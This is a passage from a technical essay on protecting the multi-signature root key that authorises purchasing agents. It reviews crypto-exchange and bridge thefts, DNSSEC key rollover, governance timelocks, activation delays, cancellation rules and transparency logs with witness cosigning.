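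Bybit's signers did not check what they were signing independently, because they all looked at the same website. Three people are a better check than one only if they can see different evidence. In *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), Trail of Bits considers it likely that the signers had no second way to verify a transaction.

The attackers left one clue, because the signature their script attached to the restored transfer did not match that transfer. Safe's server accepted it anyway, but Safe has since added a check for this. A second signer could also have caught the mismatch by using separate software to check the first signer's signature against the transfer shown on the screen.

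The same attack could work on the purchasing company. Suppose three directors believe they are renewing the purchasing agent's delegation, but a compromised approval page sends their devices a version 8 of the root file that lists only the attacker's keys. Once they sign, the attacker controls the root and no longer needs their signatures. Even if the other two directors spotted the fraud and refused to sign, they could not stop it, because a 3-of-5 rule requires only three approvals.

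*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes a separate approval path for operations that replace a wallet's code. A root could likewise require more signatures for a new list of keys than for an ordinary delegation.

### Radiant: signers in different places

Four months before the Bybit theft, attackers deceived the signers of Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending platform, by infecting their computers with malware. The Record's *Crypto platform Radiant Capital says $50 million in digital coins stolen* reports that the attackers compromised the devices of at least three developers, who used hardware wallets and lived in different places. The malware showed them a legitimate transaction and sent a malicious one to their hardware wallets.

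According to Halborn's *Explained*, the team ran the transactions through a simulator before approving them. The simulation missed the attack because it tested the legitimate transaction, while the hardware wallets signed a different one. Failed transactions were also common enough that nobody worried about them, so the attackers could collect a signature, let the developer see an error, and wait for the developer to try again. SecurityWeek's *$50 Million Radiant Capital Heist Blamed on North Korean Hackers* reports that this happened during a routine adjustment to the platform.

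The distance between Radiant's signers did not make their devices any more secure against malware, which reaches a computer in another country as easily as one in the next room. Radiant had relied on that distance, which it said reduced the risk of "a coordinated physical attack".

The attackers had to compromise three devices to meet the threshold, but they could choose from eleven signers. A 3-of-11 rule allows 165 possible groups of three, compared with 10 under a 3-of-5 rule. At the earlier illustrative odds of 5% per key, a 3-of-11 root is about thirteen times as likely to be compromised as a 3-of-5 root. Adding signers without raising the threshold makes it easier to sign when some are away, but also helps attackers obtain enough signatures.

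### Ronin: four keys in one company

The game company Sky Mavis built Ronin, a blockchain with a bridge for moving assets to and from Ethereum. The bridge required signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that confirm the blockchain's transactions, to release money. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine, so an attacker who broke into the company needed only one more signature.

The fifth signature came from a validator run by the Axie DAO, a community organisation. In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic and asked the Axie DAO for help, and the Axie DAO let it sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but according to Ronin's *Back to Building* nobody withdrew the permission. In March 2022 attackers got into Sky Mavis's systems through an employee who had fallen for a targeted phishing message, and they used the old permission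 to obtain the signature. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million tokens pegged to the dollar.

The rule required five of nine keys, but in practice one company was enough to satisfy it. The rule wrongly assumed that different organisations controlled the different keys, which a seller that can only count keys cannot check.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five signatures because some validators fell behind the rest of the network. The low threshold kept the bridge running when several were behind. After the theft, Ronin raised the threshold to eight of nine. An attacker who controlled Sky Mavis's four keys would then need four more, but the bridge would stop whenever two validators were unavailable.

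Ronin called its small number of validators the root cause of its breach and set a long-term goal of more than 100. Adding validators helps only if they differ in ways that make them harder to compromise together.

### Chainflip: 150 validators, one flaw

Chainflip, a service for exchanging one cryptocurrency for another, had 150 validators. Each held a share of the key, and any 100 could sign together. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that the service also replaced its key every three days. If each validator had an independent 5% chance of losing its share, the chance of 100 or more losing theirs would be less than one in 10⁹⁰.

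On 21 November 2026 an attacker took about $12.6 million from Chainflip with valid signatures that its validators had never produced together. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, a blog's summary of the service's own report, describes the attack. The day before, the attacker paid the minimum deposit to register as a candidate validator. Existing validators routinely accept connections from candidates. The attacker used those connections to exploit a flaw in a networking library used by the validators' software, ran code on their machines, and copied their key shares. Chainflip is still investigating and has not confirmed every step.

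The validators ran the same software, so one flaw exposed their shares together. The three-day rotation did not help because the first bitcoin left less than twenty hours after the attacker registered. Chainflip made an emergency key change and had new keys working by 08:21, but at 11:24 the attacker took another 10.48 bitcoin that the stolen key still controlled. Stolen agent root keys would likewise keep working with any seller that has not yet fetched the new list.

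Investigators could also learn more from separate signatures than from a joint signature made with key shares. Ronin could match the signatures on the false withdrawals to five validators, but Chainflip's single joint signature didn't show which validators had taken part.

### Drift: signatures collected in advance

Drift was a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Any two of the five members of its Security Council could change the platform's settings or replace its administrator. The Harmony bridge had the same 2-of-5 rule when it lost about $100 million in 2022 (*Hedge Funds on a Swamp*, 2025).

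On 1 April 2026 attackers made themselves Drift's administrator and took about $285 million. Drift's first statement, quoted in Garcia's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026), blamed a "novel attack involving durable nonces". A Solana transaction normally includes a recent marker from the blockchain and, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, expires after roughly 90 seconds. A signed transaction can wait indefinitely if it instead uses a durable nonce, which is a stored number that stays the same until somebody advances it. The uses of durable nonces include offline signing.

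The attackers used them to stockpile signatures. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from the public ledger and Drift's timeline:

- **23 March.** Four durable nonce accounts appeared, two linked to council members and two under the attackers' control. The attackers had by then obtained two signatures, enough to meet the threshold.
- **27 March.** Drift moved to a new council because one member was changing. The move happened to make the collected signatures useless.
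- **30 March.** A new durable nonce account appeared, linked to a member of the new council. The attackers had two signatures again.
- **1 April.** Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal. About a minute later the attackers submitted their transactions and became administrator. They raised the price of a worthless token they had created, borrowed against it, and made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

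The attackers collected the signatures in advance on two occasions. Reports are less clear about how they got the two members' signatures. Two days after the theft, BlockSec pointed to phishing or misleading signing requests. Drift published more details on 5 April. *Drift Protocol's $285 Million Heist Started With a Handshake* (Okoth, 2026) reports that the attackers had posed as a trading firm for six months, deposited $1 million of their own money and met Drift's contributors at several conferences. They also used a fake wallet app and a known flaw in a code editor. Either a misleading request or an infected computer could have produced the signatures.

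The threshold depended on two members judging a request separately, but the attackers had spent months winning the trust of the team around them. The members also probably assumed that a signature would take effect at once or not at all. Durable nonces removed that safeguard by allowing a signed transaction to be executed much later.

An agent root can be exposed to signature stockpiling even if the system has no special feature that enables it. A delegation is a file that a seller can accept until it expires, and an attacker who writes the delegation can set the expiry date years ahead. If one director signs a harmful delegation in March and two others sign it in May, the attacker can wait until December to use it.

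Changing the root list would cancel some of the stockpiled signatures, as the change of council did at Drift. Sellers that had fetched the new list would reject a departed director's signatures. But if only one director left, any signatures from the other four would remain valid.

### Differences between a wallet and an agent root

These thefts show what can go wrong when a group signs, but an agent root would not fail in exactly the same way. A thief who controls a wallet can take the funds at once, while a thief with a false delegation still has to find a seller, place an order and receive something of value. The seller may notice a strange delivery address or apply its own credit limit. However, the thief can use the delegation with many sellers for as long as it lasts, and an agent that changes records or buys digital goods could do its damage in seconds.

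A false delegation is harder for the owner to notice than stolen cryptocurrency. Ronin's stolen ether moved on a public ledger, but Sky Mavis discovered the loss only six days later, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. If a thief shows a false delegation only to a few sellers, the owner might not hear about it until the invoices arrive.

Directors should find a delegation easier to read than Bybit's signers found a contract call, because a device can display its terms in plain words, such as "any goods, up to €10,000 per order, until 31 December". A new root file is harder to check because it contains keys, which are long strings of digits and letters. A director cannot tell by looking at a key whether it belongs to a new colleague or to a thief.

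Roots also sign far less often than busy wallets. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) describes the theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October. One of the wallets involved had handled more than 31 million transactions. People cannot approve that many payments, so an exchange's systems sign them automatically. The attackers got those systems to sign their transactions without stealing any keys. Donnelly says the exchange Bitget lost $387 million the same way in September. *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* (Tomlin, 2026) adds that the attack relied partly on an Ethereum feature that lets wallets delegate.

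If a root key signs only a hundred documents a year, people have time to read each one. The company loses this human review if it lets software renew delegations automatically. Even if it splits the root key among five signing machines, an attacker who controls the system that sends them requests would get all the signatures needed.

Investigators have blamed North Korea for the thefts from Ronin, Radiant, Bybit, Drift and Binance. Few attackers have a state's time and money, and fewer would spend six months gaining a company's trust if success only let them buy office supplies in its name. The cases are good evidence of which methods work, but they don't show how likely an ordinary company is to face them.

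### Physical threats

An attacker can coerce a director into signing even if the director has read and understood every line. A 3-of-5 threshold helps because kidnapping one director yields only one signature, but it deters kidnappers only if they know about it. Anyone who reads an ordinary multisignature root file can see that it requires three signatures. A FROST root looks like a single key, so a kidnapper might not believe a director who says that one share is useless.

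Distance between signers makes it harder to seize three of them at once, as Radiant hoped. Separation works best if directors don't gather in one place with their signing devices. Drift's attackers met contributors in person at conferences, where a violent group could also find several signers.

A kidnapper can use one captive to obtain signatures from other people. In January 2025 kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a founder of the hardware-wallet company Ledger, cut off one of his fingers and demanded a cryptocurrency ransom from another founder. A kidnapper could in the same way demand signatures from directors in three countries, each of whom could sign from home within minutes. The kidnapper could also force the captive to phone two colleagues and deceive them with a plausible story about an urgent renewal. The colleagues would have little reason to doubt a voice they knew.

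A director can resist this pressure better if signing takes time. If the signing device is in a bank vault that opens only on weekday mornings, neither the director nor a frightened colleague can hand over a signature at night. This also slows signing in a real emergency.

### Legal orders

A government can demand the key itself or order its holder to sign something, and laws may treat these demands differently. Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the authorities demand keys to encrypted data, but it exempts keys that their owners intend and use only for signatures. That protects a root key from this power, but another law might still let a government order the holder to sign.

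In a well-known example from February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, which would have meant writing special software and signing it so that the phone would accept it. Apple publicly refused, and the government dropped the case the next month after getting into the phone another way. An order can also forbid its recipient to talk about it, in which case customers may never learn of the signature.

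Having signers in different countries does little against a court order if they all work for one company, because a court can order the company to produce the signatures and the company can instruct all five directors. If five independent organisations hold the keys, a court has to find three that it can compel. A shared supplier weakens this protection, since a government that could force a change to the website all the signers use could trick them into signing the wrong thing, as Bybit's attackers did.

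A country can also order signers not to sign. It needs power over m signers to force a signature from an m-of-n root, and power over n − m + 1 signers to block one. For a 3-of-5 root both numbers are three, so no country can do either if the company places two signers in one country, two in another and one in a third. Under a 4-of-5 rule, a country needs four signers to force a signature but only two to block one, so with the same placement either of the first two countries could stop the company from replacing a stolen key. Countries whose governments cooperate count as one.

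## How does a delay before authority takes effect limit damage?

The attackers who robbed Drift and Bybit could act as soon as they had enough signatures, so nobody had time to object. An activation delay provides that time by imposing a fixed wait between the publication of a root decision and the moment verifiers honour it. During the wait, authorised people can stop the decision by issuing a signed statement called a cancellation.

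The delay lets people read what the root has signed before it can do harm, but it doesn't make signatures any harder to steal or obtain by trickery. Three directors who thought they were renewing a delegation could check the public copy on another computer and find that they had signed a new root file. If a kidnapper forces directors to sign at night, their colleagues can still act in the morning.

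### From publication to activation

Suppose the purchasing company adopts a 72-hour delay and publishes its root decisions in a transparency log, a public record that its operator can only add to. A new delegation from the root then goes through these states.

1. **Published.** The signed delegation appears in the log, and the 72 hours begin. Before that it is only a file on somebody's computer, and sellers refuse it.
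2. **Pending.** Anyone can read the delegation, but sellers still refuse it.
3. **Cancelled.** If a valid cancellation appears before the 72 hours are up, sellers refuse the delegation permanently. The company can publish a corrected version, but the wait starts again.
4. **Active.** If no cancellation appears, sellers honour the delegation until it expires or somebody revokes it.

The seller must also check that the delegation is in the log, that it has been there for at least 72 hours, and that no cancellation covers it. These checks make the delay part of the protocol. If the delay were only a company's promise to wait three days, a thief would ignore it.

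The delay applies only to decisions by the root. The purchasing agent can still authorise a sub-agent at once, because the narrowing rule prevents it from passing on more authority than it has. Routine purchases such as printer paper are therefore not held up, but the company must plan renewals three days ahead. The purchasing agent's delegation expires at the end of 31 December, so the company must publish the next one by the end of 28 December. The delay does not protect against theft of the purchasing agent's own key, because that key's authority is already active.

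### How long should the delay be?

Let D be the delay. Let p be the time it takes for a decision to become visible after the clock starts, n the time until somebody notices that it is wrong, d the time to decide what to do, and c the time for a cancellation to reach sellers. The delay protects the company only if

D > p + n + d + c

If the delay starts when the decision appears in the log, p is zero. If the directors then need 12 hours to confer and the cancellation takes an hour to reach sellers, the result depends on how often a monitor (a person or program that looks for false entries) reads the log.

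| Longest gap between checks | Notice | Decide | Cancel | Total | Result with a 72-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 24 h | 12 h | 1 h | 37 h | Cancelled with 35 hours to spare |
| Unattended weekend | 60 h | 12 h | 1 h | 73 h | One hour too late |
| Four-day holiday weekend | 108 h | 12 h | 1 h | 121 h | 49 hours too late |

In the weekend case, the thief publishes a delegation at 8 p.m. on Friday. The monitor reads it at 8 a.m. on Monday, and the directors agree to cancel it at 8 p.m. that day, the same time it becomes active. Sellers don't receive the cancellation until 9 p.m., and an hour is enough for an agent that has prepared its orders and can send them to hundreds of sellers at once.

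The thief chooses when to publish, so the company has to plan for the longest gap between log checks rather than the average one. To cover the holiday weekend, it would need either a delay of more than five days or somebody to read the log on Saturday.

A monitor can also read a false entry without recognizing it as false. With 13 hours reserved for deciding and cancelling, a 72-hour delay leaves 59 hours for noticing, enough for at least two daily checks. If each check misses a false delegation with probability 0.1, and the misses are independent, both checks miss it with probability 0.01. A seven-day delay allows at least six checks and reduces the probability that all of them miss it to one in a million. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because a monitor who mistakes a forgery for a routine renewal one day will probably do the same the next. If nobody objects, the delegation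 becomes active whether or not anybody has read it.

### Which clock can a seller trust?

A rule that every delegation must start at least 72 hours after its issue date does not protect against an attacker who can sign with the root key. A thief who steals the key on Saturday can backdate a delegation to Wednesday and use it at once.

The seller needs to time the delay with a clock that the signer cannot set. It could use its own clock and start counting when it first receives the delegation. The thief cannot shorten that delay, but honest buyers also have to wait it out with each new seller. If the company found a new stationery supplier on Monday, it could not place an order until Thursday, even if its delegation had been public for months. This works best when the seller fetches decisions regularly, before it needs them.

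Sellers could instead rely on a shared record that timestamps each entry. A blockchain does this, and a transparency log can too, but the log's operator could backdate an entry unless independent witnesses confirm the time.

### Thirty days for a new DNS key

The domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses, imposes a waiting period on new root keys. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures to the answers. A resolver, the software that looks up names for users, checks each answer by following a chain of signatures from a trust anchor, a public key it already trusts. For the DNS as a whole, that anchor is the root zone's key. Like our seller, a resolver must learn about new root keys without accepting one from a thief.

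StJohns (2007), in *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors*, describes the procedure, which engineers know as RFC 5011.

1. The zone's operator adds the new key to its published list of keys and signs the list with a key that resolvers already trust.
2. Each resolver that receives the list checks the signature and starts a timer on its own clock. The timer normally runs for 30 days. The resolver also records which trusted keys signed the list.
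3. The resolver keeps fetching the list. If it ever receives a validly signed list without the new key, it abandons the new key and resets the timer. It does the same if the operator revokes all the keys that originally vouched for the new one.
4. After the timer runs out, the resolver fetches the list again and starts to trust the new key only if it is still there.

A resolver must fetch the list at least every 15 days, and more often if it may store the list for only a short time. Resolvers may store the root's list for two days, so they normally fetch it at least once a day, or about 30 times during the wait.

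The third step improves on the 72-hour design because the genuine operator can stop a forged key it hasn't noticed by continuing to publish its ordinary list. To succeed, an attacker has to keep every genuine list from reaching a resolver for 30 days. In the purchasing example, the forged delegation becomes active if nobody objects.

Unlike adding a key, revoking one takes effect as soon as a resolver receives the revocation, and it is permanent. Each key must sign its own revocation. Suppose resolvers trust keys A and B, and a thief copies B and uses it to introduce a key C. The owner revokes B at once, which also prevents C from becoming trusted because only B had signed it. The owner then introduces a replacement, D, and signs with A during D's 30-day wait. The thief cannot revoke A without A's private key.

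This recovery works as long as the thief has not copied every trusted key. StJohns therefore recommends keeping a standby key that resolvers already trust, with its private half locked in a safe or split among several people. He acknowledges that an attacker who has B and controls everything a particular resolver receives can still show it nothing but lists signed with B until C's timer runs out.

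The honest owner also has to wait, often for more than 30 days. Hardaker and Kumari (2017), in *Security Considerations for RFC5011 Publishers*, warn that the safe waiting time "is much longer than intuition would suggest". One reason is the reset rule, because an attacker who controls a resolver's connection can keep replaying an old list that lacks the new key until the signature on that list expires. If that takes ten days, the resolver's 30 days start on day ten. An operator who began signing with only the new key on day 31 would leave that resolver unable to verify the signatures.

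### How the 2026 root key change went

The DNS root has changed its key twice, in 2018 and on 11 October 2026. The first change was due in October 2017, but its operators postponed it for a year because some resolvers were reporting that they had only the old key (Wessels and Arends, 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*).

For the second change, the new key appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025. IANA, which manages the root zone, says in *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* that resolvers following RFC 5011 were due to start trusting the key on 10 February. Wessels and Arends show that the share of reporting resolvers that trusted it rose sharply at that point and later passed 95%. The operators waited another 20 months before signing with the new key alone. The 30-day wait protects resolvers from a forged key, and the longer wait gave software makers and administrators time to adopt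 the new key.

On 15 October ICANN, which coordinates the DNS, announced that it had completed the change to the new key on schedule and that some systems had been affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, Japan's domain registry. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major disruption in the first days. One administrator reported that mail servers on older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed domains, so emails got stuck.

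Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, traced a similar failure at home to his ASUS router, which had the manufacturer's latest software, from 31 August, but trusted only the old key. Reddit's main page loaded, but lookups for its image servers failed because the router rejected correct answers signed with the new key, 21 months after that key had become public.

This is good evidence that very many independent verifiers can enforce a delay automatically. It doesn't show whether people would notice a forged root key within 30 days, because nobody has reported an attempt to introduce one. Revoked keys can also linger for years. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still had the root's first key in July 2026, although its operators revoked it in 2019.

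### Timelocks

On blockchains such as Ethereum, a timelock is a contract that carries out a decision only after a delay. Compound, a lending platform, added one in 2019. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2019) audited the change and describes its central rule, which is that an instruction must be in the queue for at least two days before the contract can run it.

Holders of Compound's COMP token vote on changes. According to the documentation for version 2 of Compound, a proposal is open for review for two days, then for voting for three. If a majority supports it, with at least 400,000 votes in favour, it enters the timelock for two more days, so every change takes at least a week. The review period was once a single block, which lasts seconds. The reason given in a proposal to lengthen it was that developers needed time to check new contracts for errors before the vote (Compound, 2021).

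*timelock* (GitHub user ryanmmmmm, 2021) is a lightly modified copy of the timelock's code, and several of its rules would suit an agent root.

- The proposer names a start time, but the contract compares it with the time on the blockchain and rejects it unless it is at least the full delay away. A start date chosen by the signer is safe if an independent clock checks it at publication.
- The contract stores a hash of the whole instruction, including its start time. Nobody can queue a harmless instruction and later swap in another.
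- Only the timelock itself can change the length of the delay, so a proposal to shorten the delay must first wait out the existing one. Without this rule, a thief would begin by setting the delay to zero.
- An instruction lapses 14 days after its start time. Attackers cannot let one mature and save it for a quiet moment, as Drift's attackers did with their signatures.

The delay also helps people who cannot stop a decision. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller* recommends timelocks because users who disagree with a decision can leave before it takes effect. Compound's users can withdraw their money during the two-day delay. A seller could stop accepting the company's root if a delegation for €2 million per order appeared in the log and nobody at the company could explain it.

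### Beanstalk: a day's notice

Beanstalk was an Ethereum project that issued a coin meant to be worth one dollar. Its users voted on changes. An emergency route let a proposal take effect after one day instead of about a week if two-thirds of the votes supported it.

On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal that would hand over the Beanstalk project's funds. The proposal was public for about a day. On 17 April the attacker borrowed roughly $1 billion in flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. In that transaction the attacker used the loans to acquire more than two-thirds of the votes, approved the proposal, carried it out, took the money and repaid the lenders. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept nearly $80 million.

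People had a day to read the proposal, but throughout that day it appeared to have almost no support. The delay came before the approval, so the theft followed the decisive vote immediately. Compound's rules block this method in two ways. Compound records how many votes each person has before voting begins, so votes borrowed for a few seconds don't count, and the two-day timelock starts only after a proposal has won.

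For an agent root, the delay should likewise start when the log receives a delegation with all three signatures. If it started with an unsigned draft, an attacker could publish one that looked abandoned and add the signatures just before the delay ended.

### Who may cancel?

The people who find a false delegation also need the power to stop it. Under Compound's version 2 rules, a proposer can cancel their own proposal, but anyone else can cancel it only if the proposer's votes fall to or below the 25,000-vote proposal threshold. An attacker who stays above that threshold can therefore wait out the timelock even if others notice the proposal. OpenZeppelin's ready-made timelock has a separate role for cancelling, which the initial proposers receive automatically and an administrator can also give to others.

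If a thief copies the keys of some or even all of the company's five directors, the directors normally still have the originals. They can all sign a cancellation, and the thief cannot undo it. But if somebody has bribed three directors or is holding them captive, only two are left to object, so cancellation must need no more than two signatures. In general, if any m of n directors can sign for the root, cancellation must need no more than n − m signatures to work against the smallest group that can sign.

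If a single signature were enough, however, a thief with one copied key could cancel every decision the company made. For a 3-of-5 root, requiring two signatures is the only way to avoid both problems, but the cancellation fails if one of the two honest directors can't be reached. The company could also give outsiders, such as its auditor, keys that can cancel decisions but not approve them.

Requiring fewer signatures to cancel also makes obstruction easier. If the signers are split two, two and one across three countries, no single country can block a 3-of-5 root. But if two signatures are enough to cancel a pending action, either country with two signers can order them to cancel every action during the delay.

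Even a successful cancellation may not end the attack. A thief with three copied keys can publish a new false delegation every hour, and the directors must catch each one. The thief can also cancel any new key list that the directors publish to exclude the stolen keys, so neither side can create new authority. This stalemate is much better for the company than a theft, but to end it the company must contact sellers by another route and ask them to accept a new root.

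### Grants wait, restrictions apply at once

If revocations had to wait 72 hours too, someone who stole the purchasing agent's key could keep ordering goods for three days after the company found out. Revoking authority by mistake interrupts work for a while, which is less harmful than the permanent loss of money a mistaken grant can cause. It therefore makes sense to delay grants but apply revocations immediately, as RFC 5011 does for keys.

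A seller can tell a restriction from a grant by comparing what the root allowed before the decision with what it would allow afterwards. The decision is a restriction if every action permitted afterwards was also permitted before, and a grant otherwise. Switching an agent from buying office supplies to buying laptops is a grant even if the spending limit falls. Restoring a revoked agent, lowering the signature threshold and shortening the delay are also grants.

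*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) presents a system for governing agents in which customers can tighten the platform's default risk settings but never loosen them. Signed recommendations from outside must follow the same rule and, by default, also need an operator's approval. A root has to delay loosening rather than forbid it, because no higher authority exists that could grant anything in its place.

Replacing a director both grants authority and restricts it. If director E's key is stolen and F takes over, sellers should immediately stop counting E's signature on new decisions, but wait 72 hours before counting F's. In the meantime, any three of the remaining four directors can sign. But three corrupt directors could also remove the other two and approve a false delegation, leaving nobody to cancel it. Sellers can prevent this by counting a removed key's signature towards cancellations until the 72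 hours are over.

An attacker can also turn instant revocation against the company. A thief with three keys who revokes the purchasing agent's delegation stops its orders immediately, and the replacement has to wait 72 hours. With the power to cancel, the thief can then stop that replacement and each one after it. The thief could also demand a ransom to stop. The delay limits the thief to blocking purchases instead of spending the company's money. That is usually a good tradeoff for a retailer, but a hospital whose agents order medicines might prefer to risk some fraud.

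The company can reduce this damage by limiting what a quick restriction can do. Compound's Pause Guardian, a key that a group of community members controls jointly, can switch off four functions at once, including new loans. It cannot switch them back on, and it can never stop users from repaying loans or withdrawing their money. A thief who gained control of it could halt those functions but take nothing. The company could let one director suspend an agent once, for 24 hours, and require three signatures for a permanent revocation. When the suspension ended, the agent could resume without a new wait, because its delegation had already been public for the full 72 hours.

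Sellers also need a rule for a root with no keys left. Under RFC 5011, if the operator revokes every trust anchor for a zone and no higher anchor covers it, resolvers treat the zone's data as unsigned. This keeps websites reachable but removes the protection against forgery. A seller should instead refuse all orders from such a root, because otherwise an attacker could turn off the seller's checks by revoking the keys.

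### What an emergency bypass costs

The company will eventually want to grant authority quickly. If the purchasing agent's key is stolen the day before a large order is due, the company can revoke the key in a minute, but a new delegation won't take effect for three days. One remedy is to let a larger majority, such as four of the five directors, skip the delay.

This bypass removes much of the delay's protection. Under the earlier illustrative odds, a thief who gets three of the five keys also gets a fourth in about nine cases out of ten, because the most likely cause is a flaw that all the signing devices share. That thief can also use the bypass, and requiring all five signatures would barely help. Without the bypass, the directors would still have 72 hours to cancel with their own keys.

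Letting small sums bypass the delay is less dangerous, but each seller sees only its own orders. If sellers immediately honour new delegations of up to €500, a thief who approaches 200 of them can still take €100,000.

The operators of the DNS root reduce the need to bypass the delay by publishing a new key well before they need it. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) scheduled a standby period of nearly two years for the new key. From February 2025 most reporting resolvers trusted both keys, so if somebody had stolen the old one, the operators could have switched to the new one without another 30-day wait. The company could likewise publish a delegation for a backup purchasing agent in January and lock that agent's key away until the backup is needed.

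The backup key can also be stolen, and a thief could use it without waiting too. The company can give the backup agent a lower spending limit, which sellers will enforce, but sellers cannot check that the backup key is in a safe.

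## How does witness cosigning work, and what does it prove?

An activation delay helps only if the people looking for false delegations read the same log as the sellers. If a thief can give one seller a private version of the log, a false delegation can stay there for 72 hours, unseen by the company, and then take effect. Witnesses make this much harder. A log's checkpoint is a signed summary of its size and contents. A witness is an independent party that checks whether a new checkpoint is consistent with the last one it saw and, if so, adds its own signature, called a cosignature. Sellers can then refuse any delegation whose checkpoint lacks enough cosignatures.

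### DigiNotar's secret certificates

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs certificates linking websites to their public keys. Web browsers accepted its certificates for any site, so anyone who could sign certificates with its keys could impersonate Google. *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the 2011 breach, gives the timeline.

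- **17 June.** An intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers.
- **1 July.** The intruder reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers.
- **10 July.** The intruder issued the first false certificate.
- **19 July.** DigiNotar detected the breach. It revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month it believed the problem was contained.
- **28 August.** Somebody publicly posted a false certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had not revoked.

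Attackers had been using the google.com certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, but the intruder controlled the servers that sent signing requests to the module.

DigiNotar told nobody outside the company about the attack until a user in Iran tried to log in to Gmail, got a browser warning and wrote about it on a forum, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). The warning appeared because Chrome had a built-in list of the keys for Google's own sites. A false certificate for a smaller site would probably have gone unnoticed. DigiNotar went bankrupt. *Operation Black Tulip*, a note by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists the company's failure to report the attack promptly as a major issue.

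Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not say whether there were more. The intruder controlled the servers where DigiNotar stored its signing records and had tampered with the records, so finding no false certificates in them did not prove that none had been issued. Some false certificates might have had the same serial numbers as real ones. Nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers.

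A company whose agent root key is stolen has the same problem, because its own records don't show what the thief has signed. A public log run by someone else can show this if verifiers reject anything not in it. Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs that Google engineers designed after the DigiNotar attack, applies this rule to websites. If browsers had required logging in 2011, the intruder would have had to publish the google.com certificate, and Google could have found it by searching the logs for its own name.

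### Proofs from a four-entry log

Most transparency logs use a Merkle tree so that a seller can check one entry without downloading the whole log. The tree hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash is left.

Suppose the purchasing company's log has four entries: a root file, the purchasing agent's delegation, a revocation and a backup agent's delegation. Call their hashes h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. The log's software then computes

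- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)
- h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- T₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

where H is the hash function. T₄ is the top hash. (Engineers call it the root hash, but it has nothing to do with the root key.) The checkpoint consists of the log's name, its size, here four, the top hash and the log's signature.

An **inclusion proof** shows that an entry is in the log. For the purchasing agent's delegation, the proof consists of h₁ and h₃₄. The seller hashes the delegation to get h₂, combines it with h₁ to get h₁₂, combines that with h₃₄, and checks that the result equals T₄. If the log operator had left the delegation out, they would need to find two inputs with the same hash to produce a proof that passes this check. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size, so a proof for a log of 20 million entries needs at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

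A **consistency proof** shows that a log has only grown. When the log had three entries, its top hash was T₃ = H(h₁₂, h₃). Somebody who saved T₃ and now receives the new top hash, T₄, needs h₁₂, h₃ and h₄ to check that H(h₁₂, h₃) equals T₃ and that H(h₁₂, H(h₃, h₄)) equals T₄. Both checks use the same h₁₂ and h₃, so one of them would fail if the operator had altered any of the first three entries.

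Neither proof can show that an entry is absent. To find out whether the company has cancelled a delegation, a seller has to read the later entries or rely on someone who does. If the root signs only a hundred documents a year, the seller can download the whole log and recompute the top hash.

### One log, two histories

The proofs tie an entry to a particular checkpoint, but they can't show that everyone has received the same checkpoint. A dishonest operator, or a thief with the log's signing key, can create a split view by keeping two versions of the four-entry log and giving them to different parties. Both versions start with the same three entries. In the version the company's monitor receives, the fourth entry is the backup agent's delegation. In the seller's version, it is the thief's delegation for €2 million per order. Each version has a valid signature and valid proofs.

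If the monitor and the seller compared checkpoints, they would find two different signed top hashes for a log of the same size, which is proof of misconduct. Such comparisons, called gossip, often fail when they are most needed, because an attacker who controls a seller's internet connection can block them. They also tend to happen after the seller has accepted the delegation.

*Fortress* (2026), a paper on transparency logs for messaging services, points out that if users can reach each other only through the server they want to check, the server's operator can alter the checkpoints they exchange. Signing the messages doesn't help, because the users would have to get each other's public keys from the same server.

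### CoSi: cosigning by thousands

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2016) proposed making the comparison before anyone relies on a statement. An authority publishes its public key together with a list of witnesses and their keys. It sends each new statement to the witnesses, and clients reject the statement unless enough of them have cosigned. A thief with the authority's key must therefore either control enough witnesses or submit the false statement to honest ones, who may publish it. The client can check the cosignatures without an internet connection, so an attacker can't avoid the check by disconnecting it.

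An authority with a few witnesses can attach their separate signatures, but Syta and colleagues found that this became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Their protocol, CoSi, combines thousands of Schnorr signatures into one. It arranges the witnesses in a tree with the authority at the top, and each signing round passes messages up and down the tree in four phases.

1. **Announcement.** The authority sends word down the tree that a round is starting, usually with the statement to sign.
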